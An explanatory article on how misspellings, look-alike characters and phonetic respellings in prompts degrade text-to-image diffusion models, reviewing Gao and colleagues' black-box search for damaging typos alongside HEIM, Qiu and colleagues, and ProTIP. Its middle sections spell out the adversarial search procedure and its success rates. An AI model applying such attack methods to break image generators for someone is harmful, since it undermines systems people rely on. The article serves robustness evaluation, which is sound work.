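# How typos, look-alike characters and phonetic misspellings in prompts affect text-to-image diffusion models

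## How can a misspelled word change a generated image?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a written description called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, released as open source in 2022, is the model researchers have studied most. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports that it had more than 10 million users within two months of release and had generated about 12 billion images by the time the survey was written.

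Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* that changing a few characters, in ways people do by accident, could make Stable Diffusion draw something other than what the prompt described. They found these changes by searching for damaging ones. People don't choose their typos for the damage they do, so the worst typo a search can find may be a poor guide to the effect of a typical one. Judging either requires knowing how the letters of a prompt affect the image.

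### From prompt to picture

A small program called the tokenizer first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list of about 49,000 entries. Scrapbox's *CLIP*, a page of programming notes, shows real output for "A painting of a cat", which becomes 320, 3086, 539, 320, 2368, plus one number that marks the start and one that marks the end. The number 320 stands for "a" both times. Gao and colleagues use the prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" as an example. Its ten words are all common, so each should also become one token.

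The numbers then go to the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into the vectors that guide image generation. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI trained to give matching texts and images similar vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the training, which used 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, the training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own text, and lowered it between that image and all the other texts. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 froze the finished text encoder (Greenberg, 2025, *Demystifying Flux Architecture*), so their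 training did not change how it handles misspellings.

The encoder produces one vector per token, typically 768 numbers long. It has room for 77 tokens, and padding fills the unused places. Each vector depends on its own token and the tokens before it, so the vector for "ball" in "red ball" can encode that the ball is red. It does not depend on later tokens, because Radford and colleagues designed the encoder to mask them.

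The image starts as a grid of random numbers. A second network, the U-Net, estimates the noise in the grid, which it learned to do from real images with added noise. The model removes some of the estimated noise, and the U-Net makes a new estimate. These steps repeat until the grid holds a clean image in compressed form, which a decoder expands into pixels.

The prompt enters this loop through cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished image yields a query vector Q, and each token's vector yields a key K and a value V. The network then computes

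softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the key vectors. In words: the network compares a location's query with every token's key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. A patch near the bottom of the picture might draw mostly on "grass", and one in the middle on "red" and "ball".

Stable Diffusion also exaggerates the prompt's influence on purpose. At each step the U-Net makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt's vectors c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and combines them. Zhang and colleagues give the formula, which in slightly shortened notation is

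ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · (ε(c) − ε(∅)), with α greater than 1.

The bracketed term is the difference that the prompt makes, and α magnifies it. An error in the text vectors therefore affects every step, and α magnifies that error along with the rest of the prompt's effect.

### What one wrong letter does to a token

After the tokenizer, no part of this chain has access to the letters. The 2022 paper *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* calls such text encoders "character-blind" and lists those of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen among them. A person can easily see that "rde" is "red" with two letters swapped, but the token numbers don't preserve that resemblance.

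CLIP's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, following a list of joins based on which combinations are frequent in a large body of text. A common word ends up as a single token. A wrong letter in the middle blocks some joins and makes others possible, so the resulting tokens may have nothing to do with the word.

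*From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives examples from a language model's tokenizer, which works in much the same way. The tokenizer keeps "development" as one token, but an extra letter turns it into "develfopment", which splits into "dev", "elf" (an unrelated word), "op" and "ment". With one letter missing, "develoment" splits into "de", "vel" and "oment". *TokSuite* (2025), which compares language-model tokenizers, found that those that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such errors, since splitting a word changes their output more.

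CLIP's own tokenizer behaves the same way. Deno's *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port* encodes "magnificent" as token 10724 but "magnificently" as 9725 followed by 2922, so adding two letters removes the original token. The port's documentation also shows that the tokenizer separates digits from letters and from each other, splitting "abc123" into "abc", "1", "2" and "3". Typing a zero for the letter o in "on" must therefore replace the token for "on" with separate tokens for "0" and "n".

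The damage can spread beyond the word with the mistake in it. Each vector depends on the tokens before it, so a broken "red" near the start of the prompt alters the vectors for "ball", "grass" and everything else that follows. A broken "sky" at the end alters only its own vectors and those of the end marker and the padding. (The padding is not idle, by the way. According to *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the U-Net's cross-attention covers all of the encoder's vectors.)

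The picture may still come out right. Web text contains many misspellings, so the encoder may well have learned a vector for a common one that is close to that of the correct word. The other words in the prompt also constrain the scene. For example, few words fit before "ball" in a scene with green grass and a blue sky. The token split explains how a typo could harm the image, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

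### Typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes

Gao and colleagues work with three kinds of change to a prompt.

A typo perturbation is a slip in typing, as in "a rde ball" or "a blue skky". The program makes typos with seven single-character operations, which could change the word "grass" as follows: deleting ("grss"), inserting ("grzass"), replacing ("gtass"), swapping ("garss"), adding a space ("gr ass"), changing case ("gRass") and repeating ("grasss").

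A glyph perturbation swaps a character for one that looks like it, as in "a rêd ball 0n green grass". Gao and colleagues class these swaps as human errors, but "rêd" seems an unlikely one, since typing ê on an English keyboard takes some effort. The zero in "0n" is more plausible because it is next to the o on the keyboard, and *TokSuite* lists the same confusion as a typical mistake of software that converts scanned pages to text.

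A phonetic perturbation respells a word so that it sounds like the original, as in "a read ball" for "a red ball". The respelled word may not split into smaller tokens. "Read" is an ordinary English word that very likely has its own token, in which case the encoder receives an intact token with the wrong meaning.

All three come from earlier research on fooling programs that classify text, such as those that judge whether a review is favourable. *Adv-BERT* (2020), for example, tested how typos affect the language model BERT. BERT classified 92.9% of the test sentences correctly without typos, 86.1% with one typo in a random place, and 69.0% with one typo in the word that most influenced its answer.

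### Why capital letters make no difference

Changing the case of letters, one of the seven typo operations, cannot affect Stable Diffusion's output. Radford and colleagues state that CLIP's text encoder works on a "lower-cased" version of the text. The copy of the tokenizer in OneDL-MMSegmentation, a software library for image analysis, converts the whole text to lower case before splitting it, and Deno's port turns "HELLO" into "hello". OpenCLIP, the open re-creation of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 2 uses, also lowercases by default. "Blue SKY" and "blue sky" therefore produce the same token numbers and, from the same starting noise, the same image.

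The effect also appears in image search. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, used seven CLIP-type models to rank about a million video frames against 190 search queries. For most of the models, switching a query between upper and lower case did not change the rankings, but adding a full stop did.

If a program picks evenly among the seven operations, about one random typo in seven leaves the model's input unchanged. Random typos will therefore look somewhat milder than typos that change the spelling. A search that keeps the most damaging of several attempts avoids this problem because it discards the typos that have no effect. This reasoning applies only to models that use CLIP as their sole text encoder; some newer ones, such as FLUX.1, add a second.

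### Measuring the change in the text and in the picture

The edit distance between two texts, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Sky" to "skky" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. "Red" to "rde" is 2. Swapping two letters is a single slip of the fingers, but the definition has no swap in it, so one has to delete the "e" and insert it again after the "d". Here are the three full examples from Gao and colleagues, each with two of its ten words altered:

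| Perturbation | Altered prompt | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky. | 3 |
| Glyph | A rêd ball 0n green grass under a blue sky. | 2 |
| Phonetic | A read ball on green grass under a blue SKY. | 4 |

In the phonetic example, the extra "a" counts as one edit and the capitals in "SKY" count as three, if the count is case-sensitive, as it normally is. The three capitalization edits don't change CLIP's input. Edit distance measures how different a prompt looks on the page, which can be a poor guide to how different the model's input is.

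For the picture, the usual measure is the CLIP Score: 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for a text and an image, with zero in place of any negative value. Higher means a closer match. Gao and colleagues average it over N images:

S = (1/N) · Σ max(0, 100 · g(c)ᵀh(xᵢ))

Here g(c) is the vector for the original prompt c, and h(xᵢ) is the vector for the i-th image that the model made from the altered prompt. Both have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The formula leaves out the altered prompt itself, which makes sense because the person who typed "rde" still wanted a red ball, and the score should reflect whether the picture has one.

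Although the scale runs to 100, real scores cluster far below that. In Gao and colleagues' data, images generated from correctly spelled prompts average only about 25 to 29 when scored against those prompts, so a drop of four or five points is much bigger than it sounds. The score also has CLIP's weaknesses. Tran and Rossetto found signs that CLIP often ignores word order, so for the prompt "a red ball on green grass", a picture of a green ball on red grass might score nearly as well as a correct one.

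### One prompt, many images

A diffusion model starts each image from new random noise, so the same prompt can produce different images. A prompt that mentions a ball can produce a beach ball in one image, a small rubber ball in the next, and occasionally no ball at all. Each prompt therefore corresponds to a range of possible images, some more likely than others. Gao and colleagues write this range as a probability distribution, p(x|c), over images x given the text c, and ask how far the distribution moves when c changes.

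A single before-and-after pair of images proves very little. Suppose a model leaves out the red ball in one of every ten images, even when the prompt is spelled correctly. If someone misspells "red" and generates one image, there is a one in ten chance that the ball will be missing even if the typo has no effect. Conversely, a typo that ruins half of all images will look harmless in half of all single tries. Starting both prompts from identical noise makes the two images easier to compare, but it still tests only one of a practically endless number of starting points.

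Gao and colleagues typically generate 15 images per prompt for the CLIP Score. If the images are independent, averaging over 15 of them reduces random scatter by a factor of √15, or nearly 4. That is enough to detect a typo that spoils most of the pictures. A typo that spoils one picture in twenty could easily be missed, since the chance that it spoils none of the 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

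## What did Gao and colleagues test, and how much damage did they find?

Gao and colleagues framed the question as an optimization problem. Given a prompt c, find a text c′ that stays close to it but moves the model's images as far as possible from what c would have produced:

max over c′ of D(p(x|c′) ‖ p(x|c)), with d(c, c′) ≤ ε

D is a divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The condition on the right keeps the distance d between the two texts within a budget ε. The "max" means that a solution is a worst-case perturbation, the most damaging change within the budget. According to *ProTIP* (2024), a later method for checking text-to-image models against random errors, the earlier work on typos, glyphs and phonetic errors covered only this worst case.

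Nobody can compute D exactly, because a diffusion model doesn't provide a usable probability for each image it generates. Gao and colleagues therefore tried four ways of estimating D from two sets of N images, one generated from the original prompt and the other from the altered prompt.

### Comparing two sets of images

The maximum mean discrepancy ignores the text altogether. An image encoder turns every picture into a vector, and the estimate compares the similarities within each set with the similarities between the sets. Gao and colleagues use cosine similarity, in which case the formula simplifies to

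D = ‖m(c′) − m(c)‖²

where m(c) is the average of the image vectors for prompt c, after scaling each to length 1. The measure is then just the squared distance between two averages. It responds to any shift in what the pictures show, even one that the prompt leaves open. If a typo turned every rubber ball into a beach ball, the average would move, although both kinds of picture fit the prompt.

The two-sample t-test uses only the fit between picture and prompt. Each image gets a single number, its CLIP similarity to the original prompt, and the test compares the two sets of numbers. For sets of equal size its standard form is

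t = (s̄ − s̄′) / √((v + v′)/N)

where s̄ and v are the mean and variance for the original images and s̄′ and v′ those for the altered prompt. Suppose 15 original images average 28 and 15 altered ones average 24, with a standard deviation of 3 in both sets. Then t is 4 divided by about 1.1, or 3.7, which chance alone would rarely produce. Gao and colleagues also tried other two-sample tests, and the t-test gave the most successful attacks.

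The remaining two estimates start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and treat CLIP similarity as a stand-in for the logarithm of a probability. The derivation yields one term that grows as the pictures fit the original prompt less well, and another that grows as the pictures become less varied. A handful of images is too few to measure variety, so Gao and colleagues put a lower bound in place of the second term. In the version they call KL-1, the bound is the pictures' similarity to the altered prompt, which gives

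k · m(c′)ᵀ(g(c′) − g(c))

with g for CLIP's text vector and k for a constant. The trouble is that g(c′) changes with every misspelling. A search can raise this value by finding a misspelling whose text vector happens to lie near the pictures, whether or not the pictures have changed. KL-2 avoids this by using a fixed set of common texts instead of the altered prompt. Its value is high when the pictures fit some of those texts well and the original prompt badly.

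### How the search finds a damaging change

The search is a black-box attack, meaning it sends prompts to the model and uses only the images that come back. It starts by ranking the words. For "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky", the program deletes each of the ten words in turn, generates images from each shortened prompt, and estimates D between these images and the images from the full prompt. Deleting "ball" would probably change the images far more than deleting "a", so "ball" would rank near the top.

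The program then takes the top word, picks a character at random and applies a random operation of the chosen kind, such as a deletion or a swap. It does this five times, generates images from all five altered prompts, and keeps the prompt with the largest D. If D is still below a preset threshold, it moves on to the next word in the ranking, up to a fixed number of steps. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and does not revise earlier choices.

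Trying five typos per word makes the search much more likely to find a damaging one. If a random typo in the word "ball" had a 20% chance of ruining most of the pictures, the worst of five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five fail, the search gets five more tries on the next word.

But five tries cover only a small part of the possible typos. Inserting one letter into "ball" can produce 126 different strings, and the other operations add more. The program therefore finds a fairly bad typo in an important word, but a more thorough search could well find a worse one. The success rates below are best read as a lower limit on the worst-case damage to these prompts.

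### Choosing between the four estimates

To choose an estimate, Gao and colleagues ran a trial on Stable Diffusion with 50 captions from the SBU Corpus, a collection of captioned images, and 50 prompts from ChatGPT, which they asked to "generate 50 basic prompts used for image synthesis". They raised the perturbation rate, the share of a prompt's words they altered, from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and tracked the CLIP Score. They also plotted a random baseline.

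On the ChatGPT prompts, the score fell with every method as the rate rose. At rates below 50%, the mean discrepancy, KL-2 and the t-test each lowered it more than twice as fast as random changes did, for both typos and glyphs. KL-1 was about as weak as the random baseline, which is consistent with the flaw in its formula. The mean discrepancy and the t-test did best overall, and the t-test was ahead on the SBU captions, so Gao and colleagues kept these two for the main experiment.

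The right-hand end of the SBU curves is the most informative part. At a rate of 100%, every method has altered every word, so the ranking of words no longer matters. Random changes still did less damage there than the searches. What remains of the search at that point is the habit of keeping the worst of several attempts, and that alone must have made a visible difference. (A few typos that Gao and colleagues made by hand, without a search, also did little harm.)

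Gao and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison, on 20 prompts from each source, to test whether using sets of images is worth the extra computation. With typos, a search guided by the t-test did more damage than one that relied on a single fixed image, as one would expect if a single image is mostly noise.

All these scores come from CLIP, which also guided the search. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two roles by using the CLIP model ViT-L/14 for the attack and ViT-L/14-336 for the evaluation. But the two models have the same architecture with different image sizes, and they probably make many of the same errors. Because the search aimed to lower a nearly identical score, a drop in the evaluation score is weaker evidence than it looks. This makes the human ratings in the main experiment more important.

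### The main experiment

The main experiment used 100 prompts from each of four sources. It took larger samples of ChatGPT prompts and SBU captions, and added prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of 14 million prompts for image generators, and LAION-COCO, a set of 600 million captions that other models generated for images from the web. The prompts averaged between 9 and 12 words. Gao and colleagues ran both versions of the search on prompts from each source, using all three kinds of perturbation, and three people judged the results.

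Table cells with three values list them in the order typo / glyph / phonetic. The scores are CLIP Scores against the original prompt.

| Source | Search guided by | Score before | Score after | Edit distance | Queries | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | t-test | 27.6 | 23.2 / 23.1 / 22.7 | 2.9 / 2.3 / 5.4 | 19.4 / 18.6 / 17.8 | 84 / 85 / 86 |
| DiffusionDB | t-test | 29.2 | 22.7 / 22.7 / 22.9 | 2.3 / 1.8 / 5.0 | 17.3 / 16.3 / 16.3 | 77 / 77 / 76 |
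| LAION-COCO | t-test | 27.5 | 21.7 / 21.3 / 21.8 | 2.1 / 1.9 / 5.0 | 14.8 / 15.1 / 16.2 | 80 / 82 / 79 |
| SBU | t-test | 25.0 | 19.7 / 19.0 / 18.9 | 3.0 / 2.4 / 5.9 | 21.2 / 20.5 / 19.9 | 84 / 85 / 85 |
| ChatGPT | mean discrepancy | 27.6 | 24.5 / 24.9 / 26.1 | 1.8 / 1.2 / 3.8 | 14.2 / 13.1 / 14.6 | 84 / 84 / 80 |
| DiffusionDB | mean discrepancy | 29.2 | 24.9 / 24.8 / 26.7 | 1.8 / 1.3 / 4.3 | 13.7 / 13.4 / 15.1 | 73 / 74 / 70 |
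| LAION-COCO | mean discrepancy | 27.5 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 25.1 | 1.8 / 1.4 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 12.4 / 13.2 | 80 / 82 / 77 |
| SBU | mean discrepancy | 25.0 | 21.4 / 21.4 / 23.2 | 1.9 / 1.4 / 3.7 | 16.4 / 15.0 / 16.2 | 82 / 82 / 80 |

Human-judged success ranged from 75.5 to 86.2% with the t-test and from 70.1 to 84.4% with the mean discrepancy. The study's text gives 75% as the minimum, which holds only for the t-test. Gao and colleagues warn that the two sets of results cannot be compared fairly because the two searches stopped at different thresholds.

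The changes were small. Replacing a character with a look-alike usually counts as one edit, so the number of edits in a glyph attack is roughly the number of characters the search replaced. With the mean discrepancy, these attacks averaged 1.15 to 1.37 edits per prompt. A single look-alike character was therefore enough to end the search for most of these prompts, and the raters still counted 74 to 84% of the attacks as successes.

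In these figures, a query means generating images from one text. The typo attack on ChatGPT prompts took 19.43 queries on average. If each query used the 15 images that Gao and colleagues call typical, one attack required about 290 images, and all the attacks in the table would require roughly 576,000. Someone trying to break a particular prompt might be willing to generate 290 images, but people make ordinary typos without any such search.

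Ranking the words took more than half of the queries, because each word has to be deleted once and each deletion takes one query. Subtracting the prompt's length leaves 5 to 10 queries for the t-test, or between one and two rounds of five tries. For the mean discrepancy it leaves 2.7 to 4.7, which is less than one full round and does not fit the description of the algorithm. Perhaps the program stopped as soon as one of the five tries crossed the threshold. If so, many of these attacks needed only two or three random tries on the top word.

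### What counted as a success

Each rater judged how well the original image fitted the original prompt (N₁) and how well the image from the altered prompt fitted it (N₂). An attack succeeded if N₁ − N₂ was greater than 1. If N₂ − N₁ was greater than 1, so that the altered prompt had produced a clearly better picture, Gao and colleagues called the attack on that prompt meaningless and removed it from the total. The success rate for one rater is

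N_c / (N_total − N_u)

where N_c is the number of successes and N_u the number of removed prompts. The published figure is the average over the three raters.

Removing those prompts pushes the rate up, though it makes some sense, since an attack can hardly spoil a picture that was already bad. If 70 of 100 prompts came out clearly worse and 10 clearly better, the formula would give 70/90, or 78%. It would also give a positive rate for a typo with no effect. If luck alone made the second picture clearly worse for 20 prompts and clearly better for another 20, the rate would be 20/80, or 25%. A control group, in which the raters compared two pictures from the same unaltered prompt, would have shown how high the rate is by chance alone, but the results tables contain none.

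However, luck cannot explain most of the damage. To reach 70% by chance, about 41 prompts in 100 would have to come out clearly worse and another 41 clearly better, which would make Stable Diffusion close to useless even with perfect spelling. Unless the raters saw newly generated images, the search could also exaggerate the damage by keeping whichever attempt happened to look worst, but averaging over 15 images limits this too. It seems safe to conclude that the search found real damage for most prompts and that the exact percentages are somewhat too high.

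Gao and colleagues do not give the rating scale, so it is harder to tell how bad a "success" looks. A difference of more than 1 would be a serious failure on a scale from 1 to 3 but a modest one on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Where the scores and the raters disagree

Within a single source of prompts, larger drops in the CLIP Score tend to go with more successes, but only loosely. Under the mean discrepancy, phonetic changes to ChatGPT prompts lowered the score only from 27.61 to 26.08, yet 80% of them counted as successes. Under the t-test, the score for the same prompts fell more than three times as much, but the success rate rose by only six percentage points.

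The pattern reverses across sources. DiffusionDB had the largest drops with the t-test, more than six points for every kind of perturbation, but also the lowest success rates. This may be because prompts for image generators often contain terms for style and quality, and a typo in one of these can lower the CLIP Score while the picture still shows the right subject. The raters may also have noticed errors that hardly affect the CLIP Score, such as a wrong number of objects. Neither explanation has been tested. In any case, the change in the score is a poor substitute for asking people whether the picture is still right.

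Gao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT prompts and LAION-COCO captions are easier to attack, possibly because they describe scenes more clearly. The raters' figures support this only for the ChatGPT prompts. With the t-test, attacks on SBU captions succeeded more often than attacks on LAION-COCO captions for all three kinds of change.

### Which kind of change does the most harm?

In the trial on SBU captions, where all three kinds of perturbation altered the same share of words, glyph perturbations lowered the score fastest, followed by typos and then phonetic perturbations. Gao and colleagues attribute this to glyph perturbations completely disrupting the original word's vector. This fits the earlier examples, since "rêd" loses the token for "red", while "read" probably remains a single token.

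The main experiment does not rank the three kinds of attack so clearly, since each search stopped once it had done enough damage. The number of edits and queries each kind needed is a better guide. Glyph attacks required fewer edits than typo attacks for all four sources under both searches, and fewer queries in seven of the eight comparisons. Phonetic attacks had by far the largest edit distances, but capital letters may account for part of that. Gao and colleagues based their phonetic rule on *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022), whose collection of respellings is case-sensitive. As the "SKY" example showed, capitals add to the edit distance without changing the tokens CLIP receives.

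### Are these mistakes that people make?

The collection by Le and colleagues contains more than 600,000 respellings from 18 million sentences that people wrote online. Many of the respellings are intentional. "DemocRATs" is an insult, and others are attempts to get an offensive word past a filter. Le and colleagues deliberately chose sources likely to contain such writing.

They also checked TextBugger, an earlier attack program that Gao and colleagues cite for their typo and glyph rules. For five offensive words, 51.6% of TextBugger's variants appeared in the comments of at least 50 different Reddit users. For a list of more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of the variants appeared anywhere in 34 million news comments. People disguise offensive words on purpose, so the figures for ordinary words such as "grass" or "ball" could be quite different. Still, these results suggest that a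 program can follow the rules for human error and produce many errors that few people make.

Zhang and colleagues object that the search alters keywords, such as "astronaut" and "horse" in the example they reproduce, and they question whether the image should stay the same after such a change. They would prefer subtler errors in less important words, such as a zero for the letter O or "helloo" for "hello". The objection seems weak for a recognizable misspelling, because a person who types "hrose" wants a horse, and a picture without one is a failure. It is stronger when the change produces another real word, since a model that draws a ball with a book for "a read ball" has arguably followed its instructions. Targeting keywords is also a second way the search differs from ordinary typing, where a slip can occur in "the" as easily as in "horse".

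### Other models

Gao and colleagues do not state which version of Stable Diffusion they attacked. This matters because versions 1 and 2 have different text encoders, which may handle the same misspelling differently. They also applied both searches to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, but published only illustrated cases. These cases show that a search can find damaging changes for a second model, but not how often, because Gao and colleagues report neither a success rate nor the number of prompts they tried. They say they tested so few models because their resources were limited, and four estimates and three kinds of perturbation already made 12 combinations.

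More recent evidence covers more models but is less specific about spelling. In *RT2I-Bench*, Glentis (2026) reports that the most effective attacks on prompts succeed more than 60% of the time on most of the text-to-image models tested. Searches for damaging prompts therefore still work on many systems, but the attacks are not limited to typos, so the figure does not isolate the damage a few wrong letters could do.

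## Do ordinary typing mistakes do this much harm?

A search like the one by Gao and colleagues shows that a damaging typo exists for most prompts. It can't show how often people would make one, because it discards the harmless typos it tries. Measuring that requires random perturbations, which are changes to the prompt chosen without regard to their effect on the image.

Some early evidence comes from an appendix by Gao and colleagues. They picked sentences at random, decided by intuition which words mattered most, and altered those words by hand. Many of the altered prompts still produced correct images. They reasonably present this as proof that their search is worth having, but it also means that a person can misspell the most important word in a prompt and often still get the right picture. The appendix illustrates two cases and gives no count, so "many" could be 40% or 90%.

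### Captions with common misspellings

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested 26 models, more than half of them based on Stable Diffusion, in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, a benchmark known as HEIM. Their prompts were captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. At least five people rated each image from 1 ("Does not match at all") to 5 ("Matches exactly").

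HEIM alters each caption in four steps. It puts everything in lower case, contracts phrases such as "that is" to "that's", replaces each word, with a probability of 0.1, with a common misspelling, and turns each space into one, two or three spaces. Only the third step makes spelling mistakes. The first and last have no effect on models that use CLIP's tokenizer, which ignores capitals and extra spaces. The example in HEIM is an eleven-word caption about a horse, and its altered version contains no misspelling. That must have happened often, because the chance that the third step leaves all eleven words alone is 0.9¹¹, or 31%.

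This test was mild, with about one misspelling per caption, but it used common misspellings, which random letter changes often don't produce.

About half of the models got lower ratings with typos, and Lee and colleagues report that the score fell "by no more than 0.2 (on a scale of 5)". If typos had no effect, about half of the models would still get lower ratings by chance. Translating the captions into Hindi, by contrast, lowered DALL-E 2's score by 2.64 points.

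Still, a small average drop can hide a few bad failures. A model's average would fall by 0.2 points if one image in twenty went from a perfect match to no match and the rest stayed the same, or if one image in four got worse by 0.8 points. HEIM's summary doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Random letter changes in Stable Diffusion and GLIDE

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multimodal Models Robust to Image and Text Perturbations?*, used harsher typos. They altered 5,000 MS-COCO captions and generated up to 16 images per caption with Stable Diffusion and with GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model from OpenAI. Their first version appeared in December 2022 and already included this task, half a year before Gao and colleagues called their own work the first evaluation of such models against "real-world attacks". At most, that claim holds for searches for damaging errors. (The figures below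 come from a later, longer version of the study by Qiu and colleagues.)

The six character-level changes were hitting a neighbouring key, misreading characters the way scanning software does, and inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting letters at random. Each came in five strengths. The printed examples all alter two of eight words, as in "An orange metal bowk strainer filled witj apples", which is more typos than most people would leave uncorrected.

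To measure the damage, Qiu and colleagues ran an object detector on the images from Stable Diffusion. It looked for the objects that MS-COCO lists for the original photograph, and they compared the number it found with and without typos:

(N_altered − N_original) / N_original

They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image-recognition network's representations to measure how far a set of generated images is from a set of reference images. A lower FID is better. The table gives the results with 16 images per caption. In the two object columns, an object counts as detected only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.7 and 0.5, respectively.

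| Change | Objects lost, threshold 0.7 | Objects lost, threshold 0.5 | FID, Stable Diffusion | FID, GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 131 | 178 |
| Neighbouring key | 11.5% | 5.0% | 239 | 257 |
| Scanning error | 4.3% | 1.8% | 195 | 220 |
| Letter inserted | 7.0% | 1.7% | 223 | 248 |
| Letter replaced | 11.7% | 5.0% | 236 | 255 |
| Letters swapped | 11.6% | 2.0% | 233 | 254 |
| Letter deleted | 10.9% | 2.0% | 232 | 253 |

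The object counts are the more useful result. Even at this rate of typos, Stable Diffusion lost at most about one in nine of the objects it would otherwise have drawn. With the lower threshold the loss was one in twenty or less, so some of the "lost" objects were probably still in the picture but harder to recognize. Typos still did more harm than rewording. Putting the caption in the active voice, for example, caused no loss of objects at either threshold.

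The FID figures look much more alarming, but the percentage increase is a poor guide to how bad the pictures look because it depends heavily on how many images one generates. Wrong keys raised the distance for Stable Diffusion by 83% with 16 images per caption, but by only 44% with 4. The absolute increase was nearly the same (108 points with 16 images and 97 with 4), but the distance for correctly spelled captions fell from 219 to 131 as the number of images grew. The increases do show that typos shifted the images of both models, and that scanning errors shifted them least.

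### How often does a random typo lower the score?

None of these averages gives the share of typos that do harm. *ProTIP* estimates that share directly. It defines the robustness of a model for a prompt x as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the distribution of images unchanged:

R(x) = Σ I(x′) · Pr(x′), over all x′ with s(T(x), T(x′)) ≥ γ

Here Pr(x′) is the probability of drawing the altered prompt x′, and I(x′) is 1 if the images stay the same and 0 if they don't. The condition on the right admits only altered prompts whose CLIP text vector T(x′) is similar enough to the original's. A robustness of 0.9 would mean nine in ten of the random typos are harmless.

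In practice, "the same" means that a two-sample test, similar to the one that guided Gao and colleagues' search, finds no drop in the CLIP Score. A few images should be enough to detect a typo with a large effect, so *ProTIP* avoids generating the same large number for every typo. It checks the results up to five times, after about 12, 24, 35, 47 and 59 images per prompt.

At each look, the test calculates z, the drop in the average score divided by its standard error. At the first look, it flags the typo as harmful if z is above 2.18 and clears it if z is below −0.15, meaning the altered prompt scores slightly better than the original. If z is in between, the test continues with more images. The cutoff for clearing a typo rises to 1.50 by the fourth look, and the fifth look uses a single cutoff of 2.07 to flag or clear it. A one-sided test with a single look would need only 1.64, but a high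 z is more likely to occur by chance over five looks, so the cutoffs for flagging harm have to be stricter.

For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 10% of the words altered, the test found 347 of 400 perturbations harmless and 53 harmful. It identified 246 of the harmless ones at the first check. A 10% rate means one misspelled word in a caption of about ten words, which is close to what a careless typist might produce.

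That prompt was an easy one. *ProTIP* also gives averages over 36 prompts for each of the first four looks. It doesn't add them up, but the sums are simple to compute:

| Model, 10% of words altered | Flagged as harmful | Cleared | Left for the last look | Possible share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 103 | 266 | 31 | 26–34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 108 | 254 | 38 | 27–37% |
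| SDXL Turbo | 112 | 262 | 26 | 28–35% |

In the last column, the low end of each range is the result if none of the undecided typos were harmful, and the high end is the result if all of them were. A random typo lowered the score roughly a quarter to a third of the time, about twice as often as for the single prompt. Prompts also differed a lot. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the number of typos flagged at the first look averaged 47 per prompt, with a standard deviation of 32.

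These figures make the searches' high success rates much less surprising. If 26% of random typos do harm, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.74⁵, or 78%, assuming the tries are independent. Gao and colleagues reported human-judged success rates between 70% and 86%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different prompts and definitions of harm, and the search also picks the most important word. But it shows that most searches can succeed against a model even when most individual typos do no harm.

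"Harm" can also mean a smaller drop in score here. *ProTIP* designed its test to have a 70% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation. If the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 3 points, that is a drop of 1.5 points, whereas the searches guided by the t-test lowered the average by 4 to 7. Many of the flagged typos may have produced pictures that a person would accept. The test also has a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, so it could flag as many as 20 of 400 typos that had no effect. The share of typos that visibly spoil the picture is probably well below a quarter, although none of these studies measured it.

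*ProTIP* goes on to offer a guarantee: it keeps drawing typos until it can certify that robustness is above a target, such as 80%. After n typos, it subtracts this margin of error from the observed share of harmless ones:

√((0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ)/1.8) / n)

where σ is the permitted chance of being wrong. For one prompt, it reports that 70 to 100 typos were enough to reach the 80% target. This seems to be a mistake. With natural logarithms, which inequalities of this type require, the margin after 100 typos is still more than 20 points for any σ, so a prompt that no typo could harm would not yet pass. The reported numbers are possible with base-10 logarithms, which make the margin too small. The counts in the table don't depend on this formula, but the certificates should not be relied on.

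### When a typo changes the meaning

All of this assumes that a typo shouldn't change the picture. Zhang and colleagues' objection to altered keywords is strongest when a typo makes another real word, such as "read" for "red". *ProTIP* gives another example, "a red ball" and "a red bell", which differ by one character but mean different things.

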